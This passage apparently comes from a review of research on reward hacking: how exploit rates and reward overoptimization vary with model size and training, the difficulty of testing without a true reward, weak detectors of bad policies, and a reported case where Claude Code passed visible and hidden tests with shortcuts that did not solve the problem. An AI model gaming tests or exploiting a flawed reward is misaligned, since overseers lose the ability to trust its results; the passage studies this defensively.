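Two other results point the opposite way. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), researchers trained language models of different sizes against a judge model that reasons before scoring. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached the highest quality, but its quality began to decline after about 130 training steps. The next largest declined after about 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of training. The researchers do not claim to know why. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version that received additional reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap*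 cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, but declines to infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons.

The measurements do not support the claim in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that the risk grows directly with capability. A stronger model is better at finding exploits, but it can also do more of the work without them, and which effect is larger seems to depend on the reward, the task and the training. A tester should therefore run the maximizer at several sizes and training lengths, and report the proxy return at each. Testing one size is not enough, because true reward might drop suddenly at a slightly larger size.

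### Using a true reward that the designer would not have

All of this requires a true reward to score the agents against. A designer who had one could train the agent on it, and restraint would be unnecessary. The same is true of the performance functions in the gridworlds.

A test can use knowledge that is missing in deployment, such as the location of a planted exploit. Pan and colleagues note that in applications such as traffic control or pandemic response, the true reward may be visible only occasionally or not at all. Skalse and colleagues recommend training agents in a safe, controlled setting and validating them before deployment.

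Sometimes a good measure exists but takes too much compute to use throughout training. In their safety experiments, Yao and colleagues used a 235-billion-parameter model to judge answers but kept it out of training, because they wanted to study the low-compute rewards that real systems have to rely on.

Checking agents without a true reward is also unreliable. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by measuring how far their actions departed from those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Each of their three detectors scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks. The best detector on the pandemic task scored 88.1% there but only 57.1% on a traffic task.

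The reply holds only if the hidden reward plays no part in choosing the agent's settings, but Laidlaw and colleagues used it in choosing theirs. A tester should choose q or the target using one set of planted flaws and report results on another set that the designer has not seen. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi suggest that future agents could learn the best aspiration level. Separate sets would matter even more for such an agent, because it might raise its level after discovering an exploit.

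Even a hidden score can miss an exploit. Gabor and colleagues found three cases in which Claude Code used a shortcut that passed both the visible and the hidden tests without solving the problem in general. A language model judge was better at spotting such cases, and the researchers reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.
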